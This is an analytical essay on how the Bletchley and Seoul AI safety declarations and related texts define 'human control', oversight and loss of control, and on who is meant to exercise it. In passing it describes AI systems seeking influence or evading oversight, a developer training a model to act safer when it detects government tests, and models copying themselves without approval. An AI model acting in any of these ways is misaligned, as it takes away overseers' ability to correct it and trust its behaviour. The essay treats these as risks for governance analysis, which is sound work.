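# What international AI safety declarations mean by "human control", and who is supposed to exercise it

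## What a promise of human control leaves open

In a series of international statements since 2023, governments and scientists have committed, in differing words, to keeping AI under human control. Governments agreed some of these statements at summits, beginning with the one at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, and others in the United Nations General Assembly or in talks between the United States and China. Scientists have issued their own, notably through meetings called the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Most of the statements concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the fear that such models could one day act in ways that nobody can stop. The statements seldom specify who should be able to stop these models.

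In its simplest sense, human control is the power of some person or body to start, limit, redirect or stop what an AI system does. A promise of human control could be kept by giving that power to very different people or bodies. The company that trained a model could have the power to retrain or withdraw it, or a government could have the power to order the company to do so. Each user could decide what the model does on her own computer, or states could give an international inspectorate the authority to halt training. These arrangements compete, because the developer gives up any power that users hold in full.

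*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) argues that control is always relative to who has it and at what level, so one group can be in control of a situation while another has lost control of it. The paper defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that would not come about anyway, and to achieve them reliably. A person, a company, a government or humanity as a whole can have this ability to varying degrees. On this view, the phrase "human control" is incomplete without stating which humans have control and at what level.

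### Five questions

Filling in the phrase takes answers to five questions.

1. Who controls? The candidates include a developer, an operator who runs the system for others, a user, a state and an international body.
2. Over what? The object may be one running system, a model and all its copies, a company's research programme, or the development of frontier AI everywhere.
3. By what means? A controller may have an off switch, access to the model's training, a licence to revoke or a court order to enforce. Some of these work in seconds and others in months.
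4. For whose ends? A controller can use the power for shareholders, for a ruling party, for the users or for the public.
5. Answerable to whom? Somebody may be able to question, overrule or replace the controller, or nobody may.

Part of this list comes from psychology. Ellen Skinner's 1996 framework, which Chin and colleagues cite, separates the agents, means and ends of control. The object of control should be listed separately because people who agree that a ministry should control a hospital's diagnostic system may disagree about whether it should control a laboratory's research. Accountability should also be listed separately because a controller can be fully effective without answering to anyone.

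### One model, two controllers

Suppose a company runs a widely used model and wants to keep it running. A government has concluded that the model helps people break into computer networks, and wants to switch it off. The model follows the company's instructions and would shut down if the company told it to.

If the company wins the dispute, its engineers keep deciding what the model may do and can stop it whenever they choose. If the government wins, officials stop the model. Humans are in control in both cases, so neither side can use a declaration that AI must remain under human control as an argument against the other. The declaration rules out only a third outcome, in which the model keeps running although both the company and the government are trying to stop it.

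Applying the five questions to the dispute shows how the company's control differs from the state's. The company exercises control through technical access, and the state through legal compulsion. What they control may also differ, since an order to close the public service would still let the company use the model internally, while an order to delete the model would not. The company would say that it serves its customers and the government that it serves the public, and both claims would need checking. Directors answer to shareholders and courts, while ministers answer to a parliament in some countries and to very few people in others. A hospital that built its appointment system on the model has no say in either outcome. If the state shut the model down, the hospital could no longer do what it had planned, and so would lose some control in the sense that Chin and colleagues give the word.

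Requiring an AI system to be aligned leaves the same question open, because alignment is the match between what the system does and what some person or group intends or values, and that person or group still has to be named. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a misaligned system as one whose behaviour conflicts with the intentions of developers, users, specific communities or society as a whole, depending on the context. The model in the example acts as its developer intends but conflicts with the government's intentions.

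### Control and oversight

Some drafters write "oversight" where others write "control", and many writers use the two words interchangeably. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, tried to separate them by drawing on research on company boards, where the same confusion exists. They take from it a definition of control as "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action". A manager who can halt the production line, for example, controls part of a firm. Oversight means watching what others do without doing it oneself, as a director does when reading the firm's quarterly accounts.

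Manheim and Homewood distinguish control of AI from oversight by timing and by level. Control is operational and takes place before or while a system runs. Their examples include programmed limits, sandboxes (closed environments that keep software away from other systems), shutdown procedures and required human approval before an action. Oversight either reviews what a system has already done or works at the level of policy and governance, through audits, accident reports, liability for harm or a right to appeal against an automated decision. Control aims to prevent failures, while oversight aims to detect and repair them or give firms a reason to avoid the next one.

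The boundary between control and oversight is sometimes unclear. Manheim and Homewood class red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults, as oversight, even though it happens before the model's release. They put it in the same category as live monitoring by a person who can step in, and call both active oversight. They concede that any oversight meant to prevent harm eventually needs a control, because finding a fault does not remove it. The boundaries of the system are also partly a matter of choice. An automated factory line with a human inspector at the end can be treated as two systems, a machine and its overseer, or as one system that includes a human. Manheim and Homewood leave that choice to management and ask the firm to state it openly.

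They also doubt much of what passes for human involvement. A person can supervise a system as it runs only if she understands its output and can act before the harm occurs. Fuel injection in a car happens too fast for a person to intervene. When a language model changes code in complex software, often even the software's developers do not understand the effects. A person who merely approves decisions that the process has already fixed adds "a veneer of human oversight". They also consider purely retrospective review insufficient for preventing loss of control.

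Under this scheme, a government's order to switch off the disputed model would count as oversight, because it is an act of governance, and control would lie with whoever carries out the order at the data centre. Under the plainer definition of control, the power to stop a system, the government has control for as long as the company obeys. Neither usage is wrong, but a reader of a declaration cannot tell which one the signatories meant by "human control". "Human oversight" on its own is a weaker requirement. It covers watching and reviewing a system's behaviour, with or without the power to intervene at once, so an agency that receives incident reports but can do little about them could arguably satisfy it.

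Specialists have not agreed on a definition of control that diplomats could borrow. Casper and Mindermann (2026) coordinated *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its glossary defines control as monitoring a system after it has been created and intervening where needed, and it classes creating and modifying the system as alignment. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests therefore counts as alignment under this glossary, although Manheim and Homewood would call it control. The glossary warns that other authors use non-equivalent definitions.

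### What counts as losing control

All these promises are meant to rule out loss of control, broadly a situation in which no human can reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Formal definitions of the term are another place to look for who is supposed to be in control. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, written for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) collected definitions from across the field and found no consensus. Their collection includes one from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, and one from a bill that US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes the definition in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) offer another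 in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank.

| Definition | Words that bear on the controller | Is a controller named? |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | "outside of anyone's control" | No |
| Casper and Mindermann | "outside of human control" | No, only humans in general |
| EU Code of Practice | "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" | No, only humans in general |
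| RAND | "human oversight fails to adequately constrain" the AI | No |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | "human designers or operators" | Yes, two |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | "the human operator" | Yes |

The difference matters if a thief copies a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and runs it competently for his own purposes. Because the thief controls the system, it is not outside *anyone's* control, so no loss of control has occurred under the definition of Bengio and colleagues, even though the theft is a serious crime. Under a definition that mentions the operator, the theft could count, because the operator who was supposed to constrain the system no longer can. A promise to prevent loss of control in the first sense is therefore a promise that somebody will be in charge, but not necessarily the operator.

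Naming who controls a system does not remove every difficulty. The Senate bill covers a system that deviates from rules set by its designers or its operators, who can disagree. An operator who deliberately removes a designer's safeguards still controls the system, even though the system now breaks the designer's rules.

The six definitions in the table are too few to establish much about why some texts name a controller and others don't. The international documents leave the controller out, while the two American texts that name one come from senators and a think tank. The need for broad agreement may explain some of this, since Stix and colleagues single out the Code of Practice and the *International AI Safety Report* as products of wide consultation and consensus. But RAND needed no agreement among states, and it named nobody either.

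The definitions also differ in other ways. Stix and colleagues observe that some require that there be no clear path to regaining control, while the Code of Practice does not imply that the loss is irreversible. Casper and Mindermann include cases in which people passively cede control, whereas Bengio and colleagues focus on systems that actively undermine it. Casper and Mindermann add that loss of control could follow from a deliberate human decision to release a highly autonomous system, in which case someone has control and chooses to give it up.

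### Vague, general and ambiguous wording

Critics often call a phrase such as "human control" vague, but the word covers several different defects.

The word "human" is general, since it covers both a chief executive and a minister without specifying which is meant. "Loss of control" is vague, because it has borderline cases. A small failure shades into a large one with no obvious point at which the term starts to apply. An AI policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) called the term "poorly defined to date", and the paper notes that a chatbot that gets round one of its own restrictions is technically a loss-of-control event. Stix and colleagues respond by grading events by severity and by how hard it is to interrupt the harm. Their scale runs from "deviation", which is easy to contain, through "bounded" loss of control to a "strict" form that ends in human extinction.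 They acknowledge that the boundaries are inexact.

"Control" is also ambiguous, because it can mean either power over an AI system or power over one's own affairs, and a reader has to pick one. Chin and colleagues point out that people can lose the second without any AI system gaining control of anything, for instance when AI-generated fake evidence overwhelms the courts. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues make a related distinction between losing control *of* AI, when a system escapes its safeguards, and losing control *to* AI, when people gradually hand their decisions over. A government could still have the means to shut down every AI model in the country but no longer dare to use it.

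A threshold reduces vagueness and a definition can settle an ambiguity, but neither identifies the "human" in "human control". A declaration would have to name that person or body, or give a rule for choosing one. It could define loss of control precisely and still not resolve the earlier example of the company and the government. Most of the technical work on definitions goes into the threshold, so it should not be expected to determine who exercises control.

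Drafters may also leave a term open deliberately or by accident. Diplomats speak of constructive ambiguity when they keep wording open on purpose so that parties who disagree can all accept it. But a question may also stay open because nobody raised it, and the state of the research makes that plausible here. Chin and colleagues found that even writers who discuss loss of control at length rarely first establish what control is, and negotiators who took their vocabulary from that literature would have lacked a definition too. The finished wording looks the same either way, so telling the two apart requires earlier drafts, records of deletions, or the statements in which delegations explain how they read a text.

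Drafters can also deliberately leave a term open for someone else to define. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight, but Manheim and Homewood complain that neither the Act nor its Code of Practice defines the requirement clearly, which leaves standards organisations to do so. That may be a poor way to write a law, but there are at least bodies responsible for supplying the definition, and courts that can correct them.

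### What the statements can bind

A political declaration usually has no such machinery. It is a joint statement by governments that creates no legal duties, unlike a treaty, which binds the states that consent to it. A government that ignores a declaration it signed may still damage its reputation, and other governments, its own parliament or campaigners can cite the text when they criticize it. Officials can also cite a declaration when they ask for money or draft legislation. All of this works better when the text assigns a task to somebody.

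The General Assembly, in which every UN member state has one vote, has somewhat more formal authority, most of it over the UN itself. Article 10 of the UN Charter allows it to make recommendations to member states. It can also set up panels and request reports from the Secretary-General, and Article 17 lets it approve the UN's budget and divide the cost among the members. It cannot order a state to regulate a company. Many resolutions pass by consensus, which means that no state objected and no vote was held, not that all states read the words alike. Resolutions can still matter in law over time. In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice accepted that they may provide evidence of a rule that states already regard as binding, depending on their content and the conditions of their adoption. A sentence about "human control" that doesn't name who exercises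 it would be weak evidence of any particular rule.

Neither kind of text directly binds a private developer. The government that wants to switch off the model could cite a declaration publicly, but it would need a domestic statute, a licence condition or a contract to make the company comply.

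## The Bletchley Declaration of 2023

Governments agreed the Bletchley Declaration, the earliest of the summit texts, on 1 November 2023, the first day of the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park. The official version, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), does not contain the phrase "human control", but three passages come close.

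The Bletchley Declaration lists "appropriate human oversight" among the matters that need attention, in a paragraph on the risks of AI in daily life. In a paragraph on frontier AI, the signatories warn of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Later they encourage "all relevant actors" to be open and accountable about their plans for handling harmful capabilities, "in particular to prevent misuse and issues of control". A fourth clause, on developers' duties, concerns safety rather than control, but it is the only one that singles out a particular group. The table compares the four passages on each of the five questions.

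| Wording | Who controls? | Over what? | By what means? | For whose ends? | Answerable to whom? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "appropriate human oversight" | Humans in general | AI systems | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" | Not stated | Frontier models and some specialised systems | Not stated | "human intent", nobody's in particular | Not stated |
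| "to prevent misuse and issues of control" | "all relevant actors" | Potentially harmful capabilities and their effects | Plans to "measure, monitor and mitigate" | Not stated | Not stated |
| "particularly strong responsibility for ensuring the safety of these AI systems" | "actors developing frontier AI capabilities" (for safety) | The systems they develop | Safety tests, evaluations, "other appropriate measures" | Not stated | Not stated |

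The last column is empty even though the word "accountability" occurs twice in the text. It appears once in the same list as human oversight and once as something that relevant actors should provide, but neither sentence specifies to whom.

### Whose oversight and whose intent

The sentence about human oversight commits the signatories to very little. They welcome "the recognition that" a list of matters "needs to be addressed", and in the same paragraph they affirm the "necessity and urgency" of addressing them all. "Appropriate human oversight" is the seventh item on the list, which also includes safety, ethics, fairness, regulation and data protection. A government could address human oversight by requiring banks to have a clerk check automated loan refusals, or by paying for a study of the subject. The word "appropriate" leaves the kind and amount of oversight to whoever applies the phrase.

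The Declaration doesn't specify whose intent "human intent" means, and the British papers from before the summit give several answers. *Frontier AI*, a UK government discussion paper published on 25 October, describes the later stages of training as bringing a model into line with "developer values and user expectations". It treats bias as a kind of alignment problem, since a biased system behaves in ways "its developers did not intend". Its section on loss of control warns that AI could steer society in a direction "at odds with its long-term interests". The intentions that matter therefore belong to developers, users or society in different parts of the paper. The paper carries a disclaimer that it is not government policy, but British ministers' own documents were no more specific. The summit's introductory guide, the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), refers to systems "aligned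 with our values and intentions", and a UK government press release defines loss of control by reference to "our intentions or values". In both, "our" could mean the British government's, the participants' or everyone's.

The choice affects how the Declaration applies to the earlier dispute between the company and the government. If "human intent" means the developer's intent, the model conforms to it, so there is no issue of control under the Declaration. If it means society's, there may well be one, but the two sides would then argue about who speaks for society.

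The word "unintended" narrows the phrase further. *Frontier AI* covers both the gradual handover of decisions to AI systems and systems that actively seek influence at the expense of humans. The paper adds that a system might seek influence because a malicious person gave it a goal such as self-preservation. Under the Declaration, that case would have to count as "intentional misuse". The gradual handover also fits the Declaration's wording badly, because each organisation hands over decisions deliberately, and the result of any single step need not go against anyone's intentions.

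### Responsibility for safety

The Declaration is clearest about developers. It states that those who build frontier AI, especially "unusually powerful and potentially harmful" systems, have a particularly strong responsibility for its safety. That is a duty to prevent harm, and it does not settle who makes the final decision. A landlord, for example, is responsible for fire safety in a block of flats, but in many places an inspector can still close the building. The company in the dispute could cite the clause to argue that judging the model's safety is its job. The government could reply that the signatories also agreed to build "respective risk-based policies across our countries", and that its order is one of those policies.

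The clause doesn't mention stopping a system. It lists tests and evaluations, which find faults, and "other appropriate measures", which might include a shutdown. Manheim and Homewood would class such tests as oversight rather than control.

A developer that releases an open access model may also remain responsible for its safety under the Declaration without being able to switch off the copies. Participants in a summit discussion chaired by Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences noted that nobody can withdraw such a model once it is out, according to the UK government's published notes, *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023).

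### Who agreed, and how far they may differ

The published list names 28 countries and the European Union. It includes the United States and China, the larger European states, India, Brazil, Japan, Israel, Saudi Arabia, Ukraine, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. New Zealand joined on 23 October 2024. A note under the list defines "countries" and "governments" to include international organisations acting within their legal powers, which covers the EU.

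For most of these governments, the developers with the strong responsibility are foreign companies. *Frontier AI* attributes the best models to a few well-resourced organisations, and most of the firms that attended the summit's session on testing were American. A Rwandan ministry has little power over a Californian company. If control belongs to developers, or to the states where they are based, most signatories endorsed an arrangement that leaves it to others.

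Several clauses let each state choose its own policies. The signatories promise to build their policies while "recognising our approaches may differ based on national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". They suggest that countries might classify risks "where appropriate", again based on national circumstances and legal frameworks, and they resolve to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on frontier risks. A state could comply with these clauses whether it required a licence for every large model or relied on companies' voluntary promises.

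These clauses concern policy and risk classification rather than the meaning of control. They still affect control because the text names no controller, which leaves each country free to choose one in its own law. The frameworks that participants described at the summit already differed. The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) lists Britain's planned response to its consultation on AI regulation, the EU's AI Act, American voluntary measures and an executive order, and China's governance framework. Many participants said that such approaches could work together without being uniform.

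### From the draft to the final text

The words "human control" were in a draft of the Declaration two weeks before the summit. Milligan and Deutsch (2023), in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable*, reported for Bloomberg that the British government had circulated the draft, dated 16 October, to those attending. Officials hoped to settle the wording by 25 October, and a person familiar with the matter told them the text was close to final, but it still changed in several places.

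| Draft of 16 October | Final text |
|---|---|
| AI "must be designed, developed, deployed, and used" in certain ways | AI "should be designed, developed, deployed, and used" in certain ways |
| "The most significant of these risks arise from" | "Substantial risks may arise from" |
| "AI systems may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
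| "the most dangerous capabilities" | "the most significant capabilities" |
| "potentially dangerous" frontier capabilities | "potentially harmful" AI systems |

The change in the third row altered the danger described, from an AI system gaining influence while humans lose it to a mismatch between what people intend and what a system does. That mismatch could be a bid for power, but it could also be the result of a badly specified instruction. The deletion removed the phrase "human control", but the draft had not specified whose control the system might reduce. The draft already included the clause on developers' strong responsibility, and the final version added examples of how they should meet it.

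No minutes, record of amendments or negotiator's account explaining the change appears to be public. Without one, three explanations remain open.

The drafters may have found the claim too speculative. *Frontier AI* describes the concern in nearly the same words as the draft, that AI systems "will seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control", but attributes it to "some experts". It reports that many experts consider loss of control very unlikely, while many others take the possibility seriously. Governments that disagree on this question might reasonably avoid taking sides in a joint statement.

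The edit to the sentence on human control may also have been part of a general softening, since "must" became "should" and "dangerous" became "harmful" in passages unrelated to who controls AI.

Alternatively, somebody may have objected. Fortune (2023) mentioned a flurry of lobbying before the summit, and British representatives had been talking to AI companies as well as governments since September, so the objection need not have come from a state. The little evidence about particular parties makes the European Commission and China less likely sources. Milligan and Deutsch reported that the Commission wanted the agreed approach to follow its own legislation, including a focus on control of advanced systems. China's representative used the phrase "human control" in public on the day of the agreement, but this is weak evidence about what China accepted in private, because he could still have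 disliked the draft's description of machines seeking influence.

The first explanation seems the most likely because the draft closely matches a passage that the British government's own paper marks as contested. The softened wording elsewhere also fits this explanation. But neither piece of evidence is a record of bargaining, and we also cannot tell from the draft whether leaving out who exercises control helped states to agree.

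### What the delegations meant by control

British officials had spoken of control in broad terms for weeks. In September, the deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, warned the United Nations of a potential loss of control over AI systems and of "misalignment with human objectives", as UN News (2023) reported. That wording is closer to the final Declaration than the October draft was, but it does not specify which people's objectives are meant.

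At the summit's opening, China's vice minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, was more direct: "We should ensure that AI always remains under human control." The quote comes from *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023), a Reuters report published by the Hong Kong broadcaster RTHK. In the remarks quoted there, Wu also called for a system of tests based on levels of risk, but he did not specify which humans should have control. According to Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* (2023), his delegation asked for developing countries to have more representation in governing AI. That request could be met without deciding who may switch off a model.

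Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, opened the meeting by calling policymakers, civil society, scientists and innovators the "architects of this AI era". She described AI as a human creation "that we have the power to shape and direct". Control in this sense means influence over how a technology develops. Four large groups can share that influence because none of them has to give a particular order, whereas stopping a particular model requires someone with the authority to decide.

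Sandle and Holton reported for Reuters that Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, announced an institute to evaluate the risks of frontier models and told the audience that "the private sector must step up". In the remarks they reported, she assigned work to both the government and companies but did not explain what either would control.

Participants discussed control in more detail in the closed sessions. Josephine Teo, Singapore's communications minister, chaired one on "loss of human control and oversight", and the UK government published a summary of it the same day. The participants considered current systems relatively easy to control, because these systems needed human prompting and usually failed at long plans. They were unsure whether anyone could ever build a system that would substantially evade human control, but they did not think the evidence ruled out an existential threat.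 They discussed restricting some frontier development and possibly pausing it, and noted that these measures would depend on governments being able to stop bad actors from evading the rules. Governments would therefore act as enforcers, a role they do not have in the Declaration's sentences on control. The summary also warns that future systems might consider actions "their developers would not anticipate or intend", so the relevant intent is again that of developers.

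Other participants, scientists in a session chaired by the British chief scientific adviser, wanted "non-removable off switches". The UK government's overall summary also records a suggestion that AI in critical infrastructure should have an "infallible off-switch". Neither document specifies who should be allowed to use such a switch, although a power company, its regulator and the software's developer might all want to.

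Britain published both summaries as the summit's chair, so they do not show what the other states accepted. The chair's summary uses "loss of control" where the Declaration uses "issues of control". "Loss" implies that somebody had control beforehand, while "issues" can cover any difficulty in directing a system, even a chatbot ignoring an instruction.

A smaller group divided up some tasks the next day. The UK government (2023) published a statement on safety testing that lists ten countries, the EU and a group of AI companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Mistral AI. China is not on the list. The governments undertook to develop public testing, depending on their circumstances, and the companies agreed to support independent tests of their next models. These parties are easier to identify than the Declaration's "relevant actors", but they agreed only on who would examine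 models, not on who could prevent a release.

### How commentators read the wording

News coverage made it easy to think the Declaration promised that humans would control AI, which it does not. RTHK's headline about humans controlling AI summarised Wu's speech, but the report also covered the Declaration. It described the agreement as a call for a "common approach on oversight", which is broader than the Declaration's single mention of human oversight. Fortune quoted the Declaration's phrase about alignment with human intent, and treated the document mostly as a record of what the participating governments understood about AI at the time.

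Specialists paid more attention to the clause on developers. In *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration*, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) welcomed the "particularly strong responsibility", which he said falls mainly on well-resourced technology companies "and the governments of countries that house them". Including governments is his interpretation, since a government that merely hosts a developer is not obviously an actor developing frontier AI. If his reading is right, the United States carries far more of the responsibility than most other signatories. He also called for academics, civil society and governments to oversee the companies' safety policies from outside, which would answer the question of accountability that the Declaration leaves open. He warned that key aspects of alignment "remain under-defined".

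A critic quoted in ITPro Today's *AI Safety Summit* drew the opposite lesson from the same clause. He thought that leaving safety to developers suggested governments were continuing with voluntary regulation, which he considered "very likely to be insufficient". He also thought the declaration offered principles for cooperation without a plan for carrying them out. The text supports his reading of the developer clause better than Ó hÉigeartaigh's, since it places the strong responsibility on developers and only encourages them to be accountable. But the signatories also committed to building national policies, and the wording does not prevent those policies from being compulsory.

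The law firm Pinsent Masons, in *Global powers sign Bletchley declaration on AI safety*, reported that countries could classify risks according to their own circumstances and laws, and presented the agreement as a success for global consensus. *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* (Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues, 2025) later cited the American and Chinese signatures as evidence that both countries acknowledged that advanced AI could cause serious harm and that they should cooperate to reduce it. That is a fair account of the text, and it would hold even if the two governments disagreed about who should control AI.

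## The Seoul summit texts of 2024

South Korea and Britain hosted the next summit in Seoul and online on 21 and 22 May 2024. It produced several texts with different signatories, which are easy to confuse. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), for instance, puts three of them on one page under the first one's title.

| Text | Date | Who agreed | "Human control" | "Human oversight" |
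|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration | 21 May | Leaders of ten countries and the EU | No | No |
| Seoul Statement of Intent (annex to the Declaration) | 21 May | The same leaders | No | No |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 21 May | 16 companies | No | No |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May | Ministers of 27 countries and the EU | No | Three times |

The UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024) comes closest to the subject of control where it supports AI safety institutes and other institutions "including supervisory bodies". A supervisory body could be a regulator that can close a service or a committee that writes reports. The declaration also recognises the "particular responsibility" of organisations that develop and deploy frontier AI. The Bletchley text had placed a "particularly strong" responsibility on developers alone, so the Seoul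 clause covers more organisations but in weaker language.

In the annex, the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), the same leaders planned a network for safety research. Its members might share information about models' capabilities and risks and monitor safety incidents. This is effectively oversight, but without the power to stop anything.

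In September 2024, Seoul hosted a separate summit on military AI that did produce a promise of human control. GZERO Media (2024) reported that 60 of the 100 countries attending pledged to "maintain human control and involvement" in all actions concerning the use of nuclear weapons. China did not sign that text either.

### What the ministers wrote about oversight

The *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), as reproduced in "The World and Japan" Database, refers to human involvement four times. The table covers three of the five questions for each passage.

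| Wording | Who controls? | Over what? | By what means? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "meaningful human oversight", in a list of principles | Humans in general | AI in general | Not stated |
| models that could "evade human oversight" | Humans in general | Frontier models | Safeguards that a model might circumvent |
| replication and adaptation "without explicit human approval or permission" | Any human who can approve | A frontier model that copies or changes itself | Approval or permission |
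| "the capacity for meaningful human oversight" | Humans in general | Frontier models with "highly advanced agentic capabilities", meaning that they can carry out long tasks by themselves | A safeguard that developers and deployers put in place |

None of the four passages specifies whose ends human control should serve or to whom the people exercising it should answer. In the same paragraph as the principles, the ministers hope for AI "for the good of all". They also list accountability as a principle, without saying to whom.

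The danger of a model evading oversight is similar to one described in a sentence dropped from the Bletchley draft, about AI systems that seek influence and reduce human control. At Seoul the ministers mentioned manipulation and deception by the model itself, and they referred to a model's "propensity" to evade oversight as well as its capability. They hedged by saying that severe risks "could be posed" by a "potential" capability. Even so, most of the governments that had settled for "issues of control" in November accepted a much more direct description of the danger in May. This fits the view that the earlier draft had stated a contested claim too firmly. It doesn't help establish whether China had objected to the draft, because China did not sign at Seoul.

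The ministers' phrase "evade human oversight" implies that all the overseers are on the same side. Volkswagen's engineers programmed diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test and run more cleanly during it. A developer could similarly train a model to recognise a government institute's tests and behave more safely during them. The model would then evade the institute's oversight while staying fully under the developer's. The ministers' wording does not make clear whether they had this risk in mind.

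The ministers did not specify whose approval counts, so their description covers a model that copies itself only when nobody at all has agreed. Suppose a customer tells an AI agent to finish a large job quickly and approves its plan to start fifty copies of itself on rented servers, even though the developer's terms of use forbid this. The case falls outside the description because a human has explicitly approved the replication, although the developer never agreed and the authorities never knew. Approval from a thief who had stolen the model would have the same effect.

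"Permission" may also be looser than "approval", because people often give it in advance and in general terms. A company might permit a system to add copies whenever demand rises, and no employee would review the individual copies. "Explicit" means that silence does not count as consent, but it leaves unclear whether an instruction to do "whatever it takes" is explicit enough.

"Meaningful" sets a minimum quality for oversight, which "appropriate", the word used at Bletchley, does not. In the debate on autonomous weapons, "meaningful human control" means human involvement that is more than nominal, but states have not agreed on what it requires. The ministers did not define "meaningful" for oversight either. If they meant something like Manheim and Homewood's test for supervising a running system, the word would exclude a clerk who approves everything on her screen. But a company's safety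 team and a government inspectorate could both pass this test, so the word does not establish which of them should do the overseeing.

The ministers undertook to work with developers and deployers on safeguards "such as" the capacity for human oversight. A developer could provide that capacity by recording everything a model does and adding a way to pause it, even if nobody read the records or had the job of pausing the model. The developer could also let only its own staff use the pause, so a regulator would need a court order or the company's goodwill to use it. Asking for the capacity still makes some sense, because no one can supervise a system built without any means of supervision.

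The ministers were clearer about their own powers. They recognised a role for themselves in setting up frameworks to manage the risks of frontier models "in our respective jurisdictions", and a growing role in promoting outside evaluation of models developed there. In the dispute between the company and the government, officials could cite this passage to support having rules on such models, but not to support any particular order. The sentence about frameworks covers only "commercially or publicly available" models, so it leaves out a model that a company uses only inside its own laboratory, even though such a model could also deceive its supervisors or copy itself.

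### What the companies promised

Companies made the strongest promise to stop developing or deploying AI. In AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an unofficial copy of the text, 16 companies including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Samsung and Mistral AI promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep its risks below certain thresholds.

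The company makes each decision leading to that point. It sets the thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable", measures how close its model is to them, chooses the safeguards and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Governments, chiefly that of the country where the company has its headquarters, may contribute to the thresholds "as appropriate". The company must explain how, "if at all", outsiders help assess its models.

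The commitments identify the company as the controller more clearly than any of the governments' texts from Bletchley or Seoul, but they do not specify who within the company has control. The sixth commitment calls for "assigning roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources", and each firm can decide whether its chief executive, its board or a safety committee has the final say. The companies call themselves accountable, but the processes they describe are mostly internal. They also commit to publishing some information and sharing more with trusted actors, such as their home governments. The commitments do not mention switching off a model already in use, although a company could read "not to deploy" as including withdrawal.

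Each company also promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated list by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, includes published frameworks from ten of the original 16. Mistral AI, Inflection AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI had published none when METR compiled the list. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices.

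Some of the frameworks did name a decision-maker. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gave the final decision on deployment to the chief executive or a person he designated, and allowed the board to reverse it. The 2024 and 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gave such decisions to the chief executive together with a "Responsible Scaling Officer". Neither company gave a government the power to halt a model. Each framework assigns control only within the company that wrote it, and that company can change the framework.

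In the British House of Commons, the opposition spokesman Chris Bryant asked whether the companies were "still marking their own homework" (*AI Seoul Summit*, 2024). The minister, Saqib Bhatti, agreed that the commitments were voluntary and said the government would legislate "when the time is right".

### China at the ministers' session

According to Nam's *AI Seoul Summit to explore ideas on safety, innovation, inclusivity* (2024), the hosts did not invite China to the leaders' session, which was for the G7 countries, Singapore, Australia and the heads of international organisations. China accepted an invitation to the ministers' session the next day. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024) lists China as attending but not as adopting the statement. The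 UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit* lists the same signatories and says that China attended in person and "engaged in today's discussions on AI safety".

The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *South Korea's Tech Prowess Takes Centre Stage at AI Seoul Summit* reports that Chinese representatives and companies signed "ministerial and business statements". The official lists contradict this on the ministerial statement. The mix-up may have arisen because Zhipu AI, a Chinese company, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments.

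No government appears to have explained publicly why China did not sign. Bryant asked Bhatti whether China had signed, and Bhatti's reply did not answer the question. Bhatti told another member that it was "really important for China to be in the room" and pointed to the Chinese signature on the companies' commitments, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Seoul Summit Debate* (2024).

The way the summit was organised seems a more plausible reason for China not signing the ministers' statement than an objection to human oversight itself. China had accepted "appropriate human oversight" at Bletchley, where its vice minister went further and called for AI to remain under human control. In Seoul, the ministers' task was to carry out priorities "discussed on day 1", at a session to which China was not invited. They planned to cooperate largely through AI safety institutes, which the leaders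 had begun to link in a network that did not include China. A government might well hesitate to endorse an agenda set without it. This is an inference from the order of events, and Beijing may have had quite different reasons. The following year in Paris, China signed a summit text that the United States and Britain declined to sign, as CGTN's *Why won't U.S., UK sign AI pact despite criticism* (2025) reported.

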